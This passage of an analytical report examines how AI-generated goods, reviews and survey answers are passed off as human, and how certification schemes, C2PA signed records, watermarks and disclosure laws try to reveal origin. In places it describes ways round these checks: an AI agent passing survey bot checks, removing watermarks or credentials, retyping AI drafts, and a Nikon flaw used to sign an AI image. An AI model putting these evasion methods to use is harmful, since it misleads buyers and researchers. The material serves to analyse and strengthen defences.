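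No large study seems to have counted AI goods sold as handmade. The nearest is Goldberg and Lam (2025), which compared sales and production in an online image marketplace before and after generative AI arrived. AI images crowded out the production of other images, while the quality and variety on sale rose. The study did not measure how many buyers mistook one kind of image for the other.

AI-written customer reviews have been counted more often, mostly by companies that sell AI detectors. In 2025 Pangram's makers ran it on about 30,000 Amazon reviews of bestselling products and classified 3 per cent as AI-generated. Of those, 74 per cent gave five stars, compared with 59 per cent of the human ones. That fits the theory that sellers use AI to praise their own products, but 93 per cent of the AI reviews carried Amazon's "verified purchase" mark. Many could be from real customers who asked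 a chatbot to write up their opinion, and others from people whom a seller paid to buy and praise the product.

A review implies that its writer bought the product and holds the opinion given. AI wording does little harm if both are true, but if neither is, the review is fraudulent even if a person typed it, and the law on fake reviews treats it as fraud. The share of AI text is therefore a poor measure of dishonest reviewing, because it includes honest reviews worded by AI and misses fake ones written by people. AI does make fake reviews less expensive to produce in bulk, which helps the agencies that sell them by the hundred.

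### Paid human answers

Researchers who pay for human answers face the same problem, but they can measure it better because they can set the rules and watch people work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33 to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model, based on 44 workers they asked to summarise medical abstracts. They recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted text, and trained a classifier on human and AI summaries of the same kind. With so few workers, chance alone could move the estimate by about 15 percentage points either way.

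Veselovsky and colleagues then ran a larger study on Prolific, a platform widely used by academics. When they gave workers no instructions about AI, about 30 per cent used it. Asking workers not to use it and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. The 30 per cent includes people who may have thought AI was allowed. The later figure of about 15 per cent is a better estimate of deception because those workers used AI despite being asked not to.

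AI use is similarly common in survey answers. Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked Prolific participants whether they had used AI to help with open-ended questions, and 34 per cent said they had. People who admit this when asked are not trying hard to deceive anyone, but others may have lied, so the true rate could be higher. The AI answers were more alike and more positive than human ones, which is a serious problem for research on how people differ.

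Software that completes whole surveys is a bigger threat than a person who pastes in an occasional answer. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that passed 99.8 per cent of the attention checks that surveys use to catch bots and careless people. The agent cost about five cents per survey, while participants typically earn around $1.50. Westwood's experiment shows that this is possible and profitable, but it didn't measure how many people do it.

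Companies that supply survey participants usually charge for each completed response, so they lose money in the short run when they reject a suspicious one. A supplier known for fake responses will eventually lose its customers, though. These companies also claim much more explicitly that the work is human than an author who doesn't mention AI on Amazon, because a survey "participant" is by definition a person.

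Work on AI training data pays better and is harder to check. In 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported on internal documents from Scale AI, which hires people to write and grade answers for AI developers. According to the documents, some contributors to a Google project submitted gibberish and AI-generated reasoning instead of their own. Scale AI disputed the report and said its safeguards removed such work before it reached customers. If those safeguards fail, a developer pays expert rates for text its own model could have generated for a fraction of a cent, and may train its next model on another model's mistakes.

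## Human-made certificates: what their rules check

Amazon asks authors whether they used AI but doesn't show readers the answers. Writers' organisations have responded with labels for books that people wrote. The largest scheme appears to be Human Authored, run by the Authors Guild, the oldest and largest professional organisation for writers in the United States. The Guild opened it to members in January 2025 and, in early 2026, to anyone with a book published in the country.

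### Getting the Guild's mark

The Authors Guild checks its members' identities when they join, and non-members show identification to Veriff, an online verification company. The author then enters the book's details, signs a licence agreement for that title and pays $10 unless they are a member. Each co-author must do the same. The Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* describes the agreement as a promise that the book contains no more than a trifling amount of AI-generated text. In return, the author gets a registration number and a logo to print on the cover.

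The scheme is self-certification, as the Guild openly states. Nobody at the Guild reads the manuscript or runs it through a detector, and the identity check establishes only who made the promise. Yet Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* says that authors submit "their work for third party verification". A literary magazine mistook a check on the author for a check on the book, so ordinary readers probably will too. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* calls honour-system certificates deceptive for this reason.

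The Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification* page invites people to use its public database to "verify a book's human origins". A search can expose someone who copied the logo without registering, but it can't distinguish a false registration from a true one.

An author who lies breaches the licence and infringes the Guild's trademark, and may also have defrauded customers. The Guild says it may demand that the author stop, ask retailers to remove the book, or sue for damages. Writer Beware quotes a clause that requires an author to stop using the mark as soon as a book fails the requirements. The author must also notify distributors and customers if the Guild asks. The clause applies even if the author didn't know about the AI text, so an author whose editor secretly used AI, as Mia Ballard says happened with *Shy Girl*, could lose the mark.

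### How much AI the Guild allows

Authors may accept word-level corrections from a spelling or grammar checker, but they may not have AI rewrite whole sentences. They may use AI to produce the index, table of contents and title. The certificate applies only to the text, but the Guild doesn't allow the mark on AI-generated cover art.

The rules on plot have changed. When the Authors Guild opened the scheme to non-members, its definition allowed AI for brainstorming and outlining. Literary Hub found this disappointing, and authors complained to the Guild, which removed both words, according to its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*. In its current FAQ, the Guild accepts AI outlines only "at a very high level". It says AI-developed characters and plots are outside "the spirit of Human Authored", but concedes that the definition covers only the text. A novelist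 who writes every sentence but takes the plot from a chatbot therefore meets the definition while going against its spirit, and it is hard to see how the Guild could sue. Authors don't have to register a book again when the rules change, so two books with the same mark may have met different standards.

### Friedman's objections and the Guild's replies

In March 2026 the publishing journalist Jane Friedman printed several objections in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, with a full response from the Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger.

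| Friedman's objection | The Guild's reply |
|---|---|
| A certificate without independent checking is not meaningful. | No detector is accurate enough yet, and licence agreements are the standard way to enforce a trademark. |
| Legitimate authors already hide AI use, or think their own use is acceptable. | Most authors are honest, and few will risk liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars for an optional label. |
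| No study shows that the label makes a book more valuable. | Members asked for it. |
| Some authors say AI books are the ones that need labels. | The Guild agrees, but Congress has not required labels and Amazon keeps authors' disclosures private. |
| Authors may falsely accuse rivals they dislike. | No direct reply. |

The Guild's reply about detectors has weakened since the scheme began, because the best detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. Even a detector that humanising tools can fool would catch applicants who submitted AI-generated text without disguising it.

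Friedman's evidence of dishonesty is also fairly weak. After talking to small presses, Friedman guessed that 25 to 50 per cent of works, especially non-fiction, contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. Their authors had not asked for a certificate, and people who volunteer to sign a legal promise may be more honest than average.

The Guild points out that publishers also rely on authors' signed promises without checking them. But a publisher usually works with the author for months and can demand its advance back. The Guild has no such leverage over an author and would have to pay for a lawsuit. Rasenberger says any suit costs at least six figures and the Guild has no "litigation war chest". At $10 a title, the Guild would need 10,000 paid registrations to raise $100,000, even if it spent none of the fees on anything else. The first 5,000 titles came from members, who pay nothing.

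If the Guild sued, it could demand drafts, emails and chatbot logs, much as the SEC obtained Presto's internal messages. These would be better evidence than the book itself. Deciding whom to sue is harder, because the Guild relies on its own monitoring and on reports from authors and readers, who mostly have only the text to judge by.

### Would a liar pay more than an honest author?

The Guild charges a liar no more than an honest author and requires no more paperwork, so the fee and paperwork can't separate the two. Scammers may not tend to "put a lot of effort into things", as Rasenberger told Publishers Weekly (*Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers*, 2026), but the process takes little effort.

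The remaining deterrent is the threat of punishment. Suppose a false mark brings in an extra $500 and exposure would cost the author $200,000. A 0.25 per cent chance of exposure is then enough to deter an author who can pay. If the author has only $2,000 to lose, the chance has to be 25 per cent. The scheme should therefore work better on established authors than on anonymous sellers with few assets.

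The limit of ten titles a year, which authors need permission to exceed, is more useful against mass producers. An author publishing at Coral Hart's pace of about 220 books a year could certify fewer than one in twenty of them under one verified identity.

More than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by March 2026, according to Publishers Weekly. The Guild does not appear to have announced any withdrawals of certificates or formal challenges to them. Readers can infer very little from this about how many certificates are false, because nobody routinely inspects the books. Researchers could learn more by running 300 titles from the public database through a good detector. If AI had written large parts of a tenth of them and nobody had disguised it, the detector should flag about 30.

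A missing mark tells readers even less, because nearly all human-written books lack one.

### The British and Canadian versions

The Society of Authors launched its own Human Authored scheme in Britain in March 2026, in partnership with the Guild. Dillon's *Human Authored* (2026) reports that by September more than 1,400 authors had joined and registered over 2,000 books. Only members can register, and they sign a declaration that generative AI did not produce the work. They may still use AI for spelling, research and brainstorming, according to *AI and Copyright* by the law firm Wiggin.

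The Writers' Union of Canada followed in November. Its *Human Authored Program* allows AI outlining without the Guild's "very high level" restriction, so an author with a detailed AI outline could qualify in Canada but have trouble getting the certificate of the same name in the United States. The union won't advise authors who are unsure whether they qualify and leaves them to judge for themselves, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

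In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026), one of the people who launched the Canadian scheme defends it as a promise to readers rather than proof, and reports that nearly 100 authors had registered by the next morning. "Promise" is a more accurate word for what the label offers than "certification", which suggests that somebody checked.

The British and Canadian schemes accept only books published since 2020. The novelist Graham Edwards (2026), in *Proud to be a Human Author*, worries that readers will suspect older books without the logo, even though the Society says a missing label implies nothing. An old publication date is better evidence than the logo, because an honest author doesn't have to do anything extra to get it, and a book written with a chatbot today can't have been published in 2015.

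### Schemes that inspect the work

Books By People, a British organisation, certifies books for publishers rather than authors. Its "Organic Literature" standard requires that "structure, voice and character development originate from the author", as Rare Book Monthly quotes it, and limits AI to tasks such as spelling and formatting. Publishers first complete a questionnaire about their practices. For each title, the organisation then looks at accounts of how the author created the book, the manuscript's history and what it calls "signature analysis".

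This should take a liar more effort than a signature does. An author who worked with an editor for a year will have dated emails and marked-up drafts on the publisher's computers as well as their own, and a liar would have to fake the whole exchange or involve the editor. But Books By People advertises that certification is "quick to complete", and a quick look at a file of drafts may not catch a competent forgery. Books By People's fees depend on a publisher's turnover and number of titles, so it has a financial reason not to reject too many.

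The organisation's text analysis needs better public testing. Bad Banana Books' *Books by people vs books by AI* (2025) reports that *A Tale of Two Cities* passed a prototype "with flying colours". Testing one human-written novel doesn't measure how often the software passes AI text, because a prototype that passed every book would have given the same result.

Authortegrity is a scheme from the book-design company Damonza. Its founder told Writer Beware that the process would be too onerous for someone generating books with AI but easy enough for a regular author. The plan was to combine a detector with identity checks, the author's publishing record, vouching by peers and, if necessary, early drafts. A book would count as human even if a person had created only half of it, which many readers would consider a false label. The app opened in October 2024 and was on hold by January 2026.

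Two other services are simpler. The Authenticity Initiative sells a seal for $50 a year to authors who pledge not to use AI-generated content. It checks that they have a genuine social media presence and that their books are on sale. Verify My Writing runs the text through Pangram and offers a seal for a human score of at least 95 out of 100. Applicants can try their text on Pangram first, so the seal mainly stops careless cheats.

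| Scheme | AI use it permits | What it inspects | Who pays | What a false applicant faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Authored, US | Trifling amounts of text, research, very general outlines | The author's identity | Non-members, $10 a title | Loss of the mark, removal from shops, a possible lawsuit |
| Human Authored, UK and Canada | Spelling checks, research, brainstorming | Membership and a signed declaration | No separate fee in the UK | Having signed a false declaration |
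| Organic Literature (Books By People) | Minor tasks such as spelling and formatting | The manuscript's history, the text and the publisher's practices | The publisher | No penalty in its public description |
| Authenticity Initiative | No AI-generated content | Social media and sales listings | The author, $50 a year | Removal and a ban on the pen name |
| Authortegrity (on hold) | Up to half the book | The text, identity, publishing record and sometimes drafts | Undecided at the planning stage | Further checks by a person |
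| Verify My Writing | Anything that still scores 95 | The text | The author, up to $100 | No seal |

A ban on a pen name is a very light penalty, because a new pen name is free.

### Companies that certify themselves

Some companies promise to limit their use of AI. Dove, the soap brand, pledged in 2024 never to use AI to represent real women in its advertisements. Aerie, a clothing brand owned by American Eagle, promised in 2025 not to use AI-generated bodies or people. The American radio company iHeartMedia adopted the slogan "Guaranteed Human" that year and said it would not use AI-generated presenters.

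No outside body certifies these promises. The company writes the definition, judges whether it has complied and can drop the promise whenever it likes. The wording can also be narrower than customers assume. For example, a brand that promises no AI-generated people can still use AI to generate the scenery and the slogan.

Even so, a pledge from a large brand is probably more believable than a Human Authored mark on an unknown author's book. A photo shoot involves models, agents and a camera crew, any of whom could reveal that it never took place. The brand has also spent money advertising its pledge, and would lose much of the benefit if someone showed it was false. A new shop that makes the same pledge has almost nothing to lose.

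### Records of the writing process

Authors can also record how they produced a text. A word processor's version history saves dated drafts. A keystroke log is more detailed, recording the time of every key press, deletion and paste. Either can show whether an author built up a chapter over three weeks or pasted it in all at once, which a detector can't do.

An honest author can produce these records with little effort if the software was running from the beginning, but nobody can create a genuine one afterwards. They also suit some working habits better than others. One writer who commented on Friedman's article drafts whole books in the program Scrivener and then moves them into Word, where the history would show the manuscript as one enormous paste. Another commenter asked how an author could account for a manuscript that had taken years and involved several editors and some deleted chatbot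 conversations.

The simplest way to fake a record is to retype an AI draft. Typing an 80,000-word novel at 40 words a minute takes about 33 hours, which would cost $500 at $15 an hour. Someone who produced 220 novels a year would need nearly four full-time typists. A log might still reveal the copying, because people pause and revise less when they copy than when they compose. But software can also imitate typing, and if it becomes able to imitate composing convincingly, faking a record will cost almost nothing.

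The founder of WritersLogic, which sells process records, argued in the same comments that authors can easily fake revisions and should prove their process cryptographically instead. Cryptography can make a record hard to alter later, as with the signed records attached to image files, but it can't show whether the author was reading from a chatbot on another screen.

Keystroke logs also reveal the author's working hours, typing speed and every abandoned sentence, which for a journalist might include the name of a confidential source. Typing rhythm can help identify a person. WritersLogic stores patterns and a coded fingerprint of the text rather than the text itself, which protects abandoned sentences but not information about the author's habits.

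Certifiers could avoid most of this intrusion by asking all authors to keep their drafts and inspecting those of a random few. Suppose the Guild audited 2 per cent of its first 5,000 titles at $300 each. The 100 audits would cost $30,000, or $6 per registered title. If an audit exposed half the false claims it examined, a liar would face a 1 per cent chance of exposure, so the penalty would have to exceed $50,000 to outweigh the hypothetical gain of $500. Such a penalty still wouldn't deter people who can't pay it. But audits would make the Guild's identity check much more useful, because it could stop anyone who failed one from coming back under another pen name.

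## Provenance standards: technical tests of what a signed record proves

A camera can record how it makes a picture at the moment of capture, so a photographer doesn't have to save drafts as a novelist would. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Its records, called Content Credentials, are signed data about where a file came from and what has happened to it since.

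### One photograph from camera to website

When a news photographer takes a picture with a C2PA camera, the camera writes a record containing statements, called assertions, which may include the camera model, the location and a thumbnail. C2PA (2025) requires every record to include an assertion that lists the actions that produced the file, such as "created" or "edited", and another that ties the record to the file.

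An action can also carry a source type. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) gives these values for AI and human work:

| Source type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | An AI model created all of it |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | AI altered or added to existing material, such as a photograph |
| compositeSynthetic | It combines several elements, at least one of them from generative AI |
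| humanEdits | A person made the changes |

The assertion that ties the record to the file contains a hash, a short string that software computes from the file's data. Changing one pixel produces a different hash, and there is no practical way to make another picture with the same hash. The camera stores the record inside the file, so it has to leave the record out of the calculation. The technical specification, C2PA (2026), also lets it leave out some other descriptive data.

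The camera then lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs it with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate, like those websites use for secure connections, identifies the key's owner. Software called a validator checks whether the organisation that issued the certificate is on a trust list. If the signature is sound but the issuer isn't on a list, the record counts as "valid" but not "trusted", so a forger who issues their own certificate shouldn't get "trusted" status.

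The photographer then crops the picture and uses AI to remove a lamp post. The editing program checks the camera's manifest, keeps it, and adds a second one that lists both changes. The second manifest has the software company's signature and a hash of the edited picture. A reader who opens the record can see what the camera recorded and what edits followed.

In the last step, the newspaper's website will probably shrink and recompress the picture. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that this breaks the hash even if the picture looks the same. A website that supports C2PA can sign a third manifest for the smaller version. Without that manifest, the reader gets a broken record or none.

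### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the signing key signed the statements in the record, and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since. The signer is normally the company that made the camera or software, according to the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), which describes an extra assertion for naming a person. Without that assertion, a photographer's picture may carry only the camera maker's signature.

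C2PA itself says that the signature doesn't prove the statements are true. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), explains that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. When a camera signs automatically, the photographer's honesty matters less than whether someone can fool the camera. The simplest way to do that is to photograph an AI image on a screen, a problem *Origin Lens* (2026) calls the "analog hole". The camera correctly records that it took the picture, but the scene it shows never existed. C2PA allows for a depth map, an estimate of how far away each part of the scene was, which should make a flat screen easier to spot.

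It is even easier to get a misleading record from editing software. If a seller deletes the record from an AI picture, opens the picture in an ordinary editor and adjusts the colours, the editor can sign a new record of a person opening a file and changing its colours. That record is accurate but doesn't mention AI. C2PA lets the editor mark imported material as AI-generated, but only if the editor has information identifying it as such. The "humanEdits" value has the same weakness, because it shows that a person used the program but not whether that person was tracing an AI picture.

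A record from an AI developer is better evidence, because the developer's system generated the picture and can label it automatically. An honest seller of AI art can use that record to show that a model made the work. Such records are much less help against hidden human labour like Nate's. A company could falsify its server logs before signing them, and the signature would still be valid.

### Watermarks

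A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when the attached record is lost. Google's SynthID, for example, makes small changes to an image that people don't notice but a detector can find. A watermark can also carry a reference number that leads to a stored copy of a lost C2PA record. Young and colleagues consider this combination of watermark and record the most promising way to get reliable results.

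NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested Google's Gemini chatbot on five of Google's own AI images after removing their watermarks, presumably the visible ones. Gemini recognised all five. That is encouraging, but with so few images the result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55 per cent.

Watermarks can identify AI output only when developers add them. A picture without one may have been made by a person or by an AI tool that doesn't add watermarks, or somebody may have removed the watermark. Buyers also need a way to check for watermarks. In August 2026 the publication Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one. Public detectors can also help forgers, who can keep altering a picture until the detector stops finding the watermark. Young and colleagues therefore recommend extra safeguards, such as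 several watermarks in the same file, before a company opens its detector to the public.

Attackers can also make real pictures look fake, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack. A rival might use an AI editor to make a trivial change to a photographer's genuine picture, then circulate the edited version, which now carries an AI mark. The mark would be accurate, since AI did alter the file, but many viewers would conclude that the whole scene was invented. Young and colleagues suggest that checking tools should show which parts of the picture were edited.

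### Whether platforms keep and show the data

In 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight large social media platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, and only in a description that viewers had to open. All eight removed the record from the clip, according to the text of the article in the AI Incident Database, so an expert who downloaded the clip could not have recovered the record from it.

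Larger tests gave somewhat better results. In October 2025 Indicator reported on 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only one of the five platforms that had not improved since October.

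Some of the failures began with the AI tools. *AI disclosure on social media*, a summary by the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. The third that LinkedIn and Pinterest missed must therefore have come from Google or Meta. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images and videos from its AI website, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. TikTok joined the committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Meta's record suggests that membership alone won't improve TikTok's labelling.

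These tests were fairly easy for the platforms, because the AI tools came from three large companies that have promised to mark their output. Someone who sells AI pictures as human work can choose a tool that adds no marks. The tests also used only AI content, so they can't show how often platforms wrongly label human work.

Records often disappear before anyone posts the file. OpenAI released its Sora video app on 30 September 2025 with a visible logo on every video and invisible Content Credentials. Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) reported that guides to removing the logo appeared within a week. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test in which right-clicking on a Sora video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without the credentials. A user's tests in *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* found credentials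 only in videos downloaded without the visible logo. People can therefore lose the record without intending to hide anything, so a missing record is weak evidence of either deceit or human work.

### The Nikon case

Nikon launched its C2PA service on the Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. It said in its announcement that the service was mainly for media organisations and creators whose work must be highly trustworthy. Eight days later the company confirmed a fault, according to an email to customers quoted in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*.

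Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned a Nikon Z6 III, found a flaw in one of its shooting modes that let it sign pictures it hadn't taken, and used it to get a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, so it had none of the usual signs of a photographed screen. Nikon suspended the certificate service, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) pointed out that this only stopped more users from installing certificates. Cameras that already had one could still sign pictures. Nikon then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported.

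Revoking a certificate works only if validators check for revocation. In November 2025, Nikon revoked the certificate that Horshack had used to sign an AI image. The following spring, Adobe's validator still accepted the image's signature, while another validator, Verifieddit, rejected it, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026). Neither showed the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

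The flaw also affected honest Nikon users, because the revocation applied to everyone's certificates. A photographer who had never misused the camera could no longer prove anything with it. A validator that checked for revocation would also have rejected genuine pictures, unless they carried a trusted time stamp from before the revocation.

### Other security tests

Golaszewski and colleagues, who include researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County and the US National Security Agency, describe their work as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They found no fault in the underlying cryptography. Their criticisms concern how C2PA uses it:

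- C2PA doesn't require validators to check whether a certificate has been revoked.
- An attacker can replace a record's time stamp without breaking the signature.
- Validators that C2PA has approved sometimes disagree about the same file.
- Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left the location out of the protected data, so the researchers could change it without detection.
- An image from an Arizona government trial passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had altered the file.

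The first problem matters most for false claims of human work, because a stolen or misused key remains useful after its owner has reported it. C2PA made the revocation check optional partly to protect privacy, since an online query can reveal which certificate somebody is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend that validators download lists of revoked certificates instead, which would avoid revealing this. The C2PA specification forbids the software that creates records from using such lists, because they can be large and slow to download. For a newspaper deciding whether to print a photograph, avoiding a known forgery seems worth a slow download.

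C2PA's better answer to the expiry problem is a trusted time stamp, which shows that the signature existed while the certificate was still valid. The owner of a file can add one later if the certificate hasn't expired, but this relies on photographers remembering to do it or on their software doing it for them.

The two sides also disagree about how much C2PA's approval of a product means. C2PA says companies must sign a legal agreement and provide evidence that they meet its security requirements. Golaszewski and colleagues say approval depends largely on companies' own reports, and that nobody examines the product's code or how it works. Both accounts can be true if the companies supply the evidence themselves, in which case the approval of a camera, like the self-certification of a novel, relies at least partly on the maker's own claims.

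Version 2.3 of the specification, released in January 2026, adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4 in April addressed none of their remaining concerns. Young and colleagues say that version 2.3 also lets a certificate show how secure the signing device was. They concede that an ordinary offline camera can't give highly reliable results, and want cameras to keep their keys in a protected part of the hardware. This admission deserves weight because Microsoft helped to found C2PA and has reason to promote it. Golaszewski and colleagues go further and advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

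### Why text is harder

C2PA can attach a record to a PDF in much the same way as to a photograph. Plain text, such as a social media post or a product description, has no obvious place for one, so C2PA writes the record in invisible characters within the text. These characters can survive copying and pasting, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*.

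The scheme uses characters from Unicode, the standard that lets computers exchange text in every script. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) argue that C2PA breaks the rules for these characters, which are meant to select variant forms of a visible character. They concede that the method is unlikely to interfere much with searching or displaying text. But each byte of the record becomes one invisible character, so a 10-kilobyte record would add about 10,000 characters, more than a 1,500-word article contains.

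Anyone can remove the record by retyping the text or by using a simple program to delete the invisible characters. The words will look the same.

Text watermarks typically work by making the AI system favour certain words in a pattern that a detector can recognise. Young and colleagues report that paraphrasing can defeat all such watermarks and that they work less well on short passages. Humanising is largely a form of paraphrasing, so a seller who humanises a text to get past an AI detector will probably also weaken its watermark.

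Anthropic began watermarking its models' text in 2026 to comply with EU rules. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, objects that a mark meaning only "some AI was used on this" doesn't distinguish someone who gets help with a second language from someone who sets out to deceive. This seriously limits the mark's usefulness for checking origin claims, since many buyers who would reject an AI-generated essay would accept one with AI-corrected grammar.

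The main problem with signing text is that a word processor only receives the words, wherever they came from, whereas a camera measures the light from whatever is in front of it. Making the signed record impossible to remove would not solve this. The record would have to cover the act of writing, as keystroke logs do, though an author may be able to defeat those by retyping an AI draft.

### Honest makers

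Supporters reply that critics judge provenance by the wrong test, since its purpose is to help honest people prove their work rather than to catch liars. The Microsoft research that led to C2PA did begin with this purpose, as a way to show that a news report had reached the public unaltered, and labelling AI content came later. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* describes a trial of this use that the British government began in October 2026. A government department that wants people to know it published a video can sign the file itself. An impostor without the signing key can copy the video's style but can't easily produce the department's signature.

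The reply is convincing on the point it addresses, but it also limits what buyers can learn. Suppose a picture agency receives 900 real photographs and 100 AI-generated pictures, and none of the AI pictures has a false camera record. If 5 per cent of the real photographs have records, 955 pictures lack one, and about 10 per cent of those are AI-generated, almost the same share as in the whole batch. If 95 per cent of the real photographs have records, only 145 pictures lack one, and 69 per cent of those are AI-generated. A missing record becomes suspicious only when nearly all real photographs have records. Goedecke, a software engineer and blogger, also argues that C2PA needs very wide adoption. He notes that a record adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which gives platforms a financial reason to delete it.

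Some honest people also have good reasons not to sign their work. Masnick describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker wants to send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. The filmmaker's editing software supports C2PA and asked for a name, email address and country when it was installed. If those details end up in the record, a file with no AI in it could expose the source. The specification encourages software makers to let users control what goes into a record, but the filmmaker would have to know that the details were there.

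Signed records are most useful for news photographs, because the editor who buys one can also ask for the original file and the frames taken before and after it, which an honest photographer already has, and compare them with other people's pictures of the same event. A liar would have to fake the whole series and hope that nobody else photographed the event. Many news photographers also depend on repeat work from a few agencies, so one exposed fake could cost them far more than the fee for the picture.

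Signed records are also useful for recorded performances. A signed video of a pianist's hands, made with a secure camera, is strong evidence that a person played the piece. The Velvet Sundown could not have made such a video without hiring a real band. A signed audio file is weaker evidence, because a microphone can record an AI track from a loudspeaker. Neither shows who composed the music, so a pianist could still perform an AI-generated sonata and claim to have written it.

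Illustrations are harder to judge. A drawing program could sign a record of every brush stroke, which would help an illustrator whose customers suspect AI. A forger could fake such a record by tracing an AI picture stroke by stroke, but that would take some skill, at least until software can do it. For handmade goods, a signed photograph shows only that a camera took the picture. The jewellery shop C'est La Vie, for example, could have photographed two actors in a workshop and signed the result.

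For essays, novels and advertising copy, the supporters' reply mostly fails, because a liar can get a signature on the finished text almost as easily as an honest writer can. Retyping an AI-generated 300-word product description takes less than eight minutes at 40 words a minute. A well-known author or newspaper can still sign a text to show that it is theirs, which protects them against impostors. But readers have to take their word on whether they used AI to write it.

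## Disclosure laws: what they require and how far they are obeyed

Certificates and signed records are mostly voluntary, so a dishonest seller can ignore them. Several governments have therefore made some labels compulsory. The European Union's rules are in Article 50 of its AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. The text of the law on the European Commission's *Article 50* page contains four duties that concern origin:

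- A company that provides a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- A company that provides a system for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake must disclose that it is artificial.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

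Systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, so all four duties are now in force. "Professionally" covers anyone who regularly earns money from the activity, such as a self-published novelist, but not a student writing an essay. Shops and platforms that only distribute other people's AI work have no labelling duty under Article 50.

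The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give "deep fake" a broad meaning. A realistic picture of a person who never existed can count if such a person could plausibly exist and viewers would take the picture as authentic. An AI picture that makes a product look better than it is also counts. A photograph of a real car against an AI-generated background usually doesn't. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

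### Four more laws

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU rules. Lawmakers had postponed it from January to match them, according to the National Law Review. The act requires companies that make generative AI systems to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool that checks for it. Its definition of these systems includes text generators, but the duties don't apply to text, according to TechInformed.

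California amended the Act within two months. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the original version covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, while the new one covers any system open to the public in the state. This closes a loophole that would have let sellers avoid marks by using a small image generator that added none. But the amendment also deleted the duty to offer users a visible label. A buyer who suspects a picture is AI-made now has to run it through a checking tool, and may have to try several, because each company only has to recognise its own output.

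California will require large online platforms to detect and disclose origin data from January 2027, and camera makers to build it into their devices from January 2028, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) and Terms.Law (2026). The CalMatters (2026) copy of the amended Act defines a large platform as a social media, file-sharing or mass messaging service, or a search engine, with more than two million monthly users. An online bookshop doesn't obviously fit that definition.

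New York's law covers advertisements with a "synthetic performer", an AI-generated figure that viewers can't recognise as any real person. It has applied since June 2026 to advertisers who know they are using one. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), the law excludes audio-only advertisements. A similar California bill includes them but was still waiting for the governor's signature in mid-September.

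China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, go furthest. They cover text as well as images, audio and video, and impose duties on AI services, platforms and users who post. AI services must add hidden data to their files and put visible labels on output that could mislead the public. Users who post AI content must declare it. Platforms must look for the hidden data and, if they find neither data nor a declaration but detect other traces of AI, tell viewers that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. The measures also ban people from maliciously removing labels or supplying tools to do so. An exception weakens the measures by letting a service supply output without a visible label to a user who asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it.

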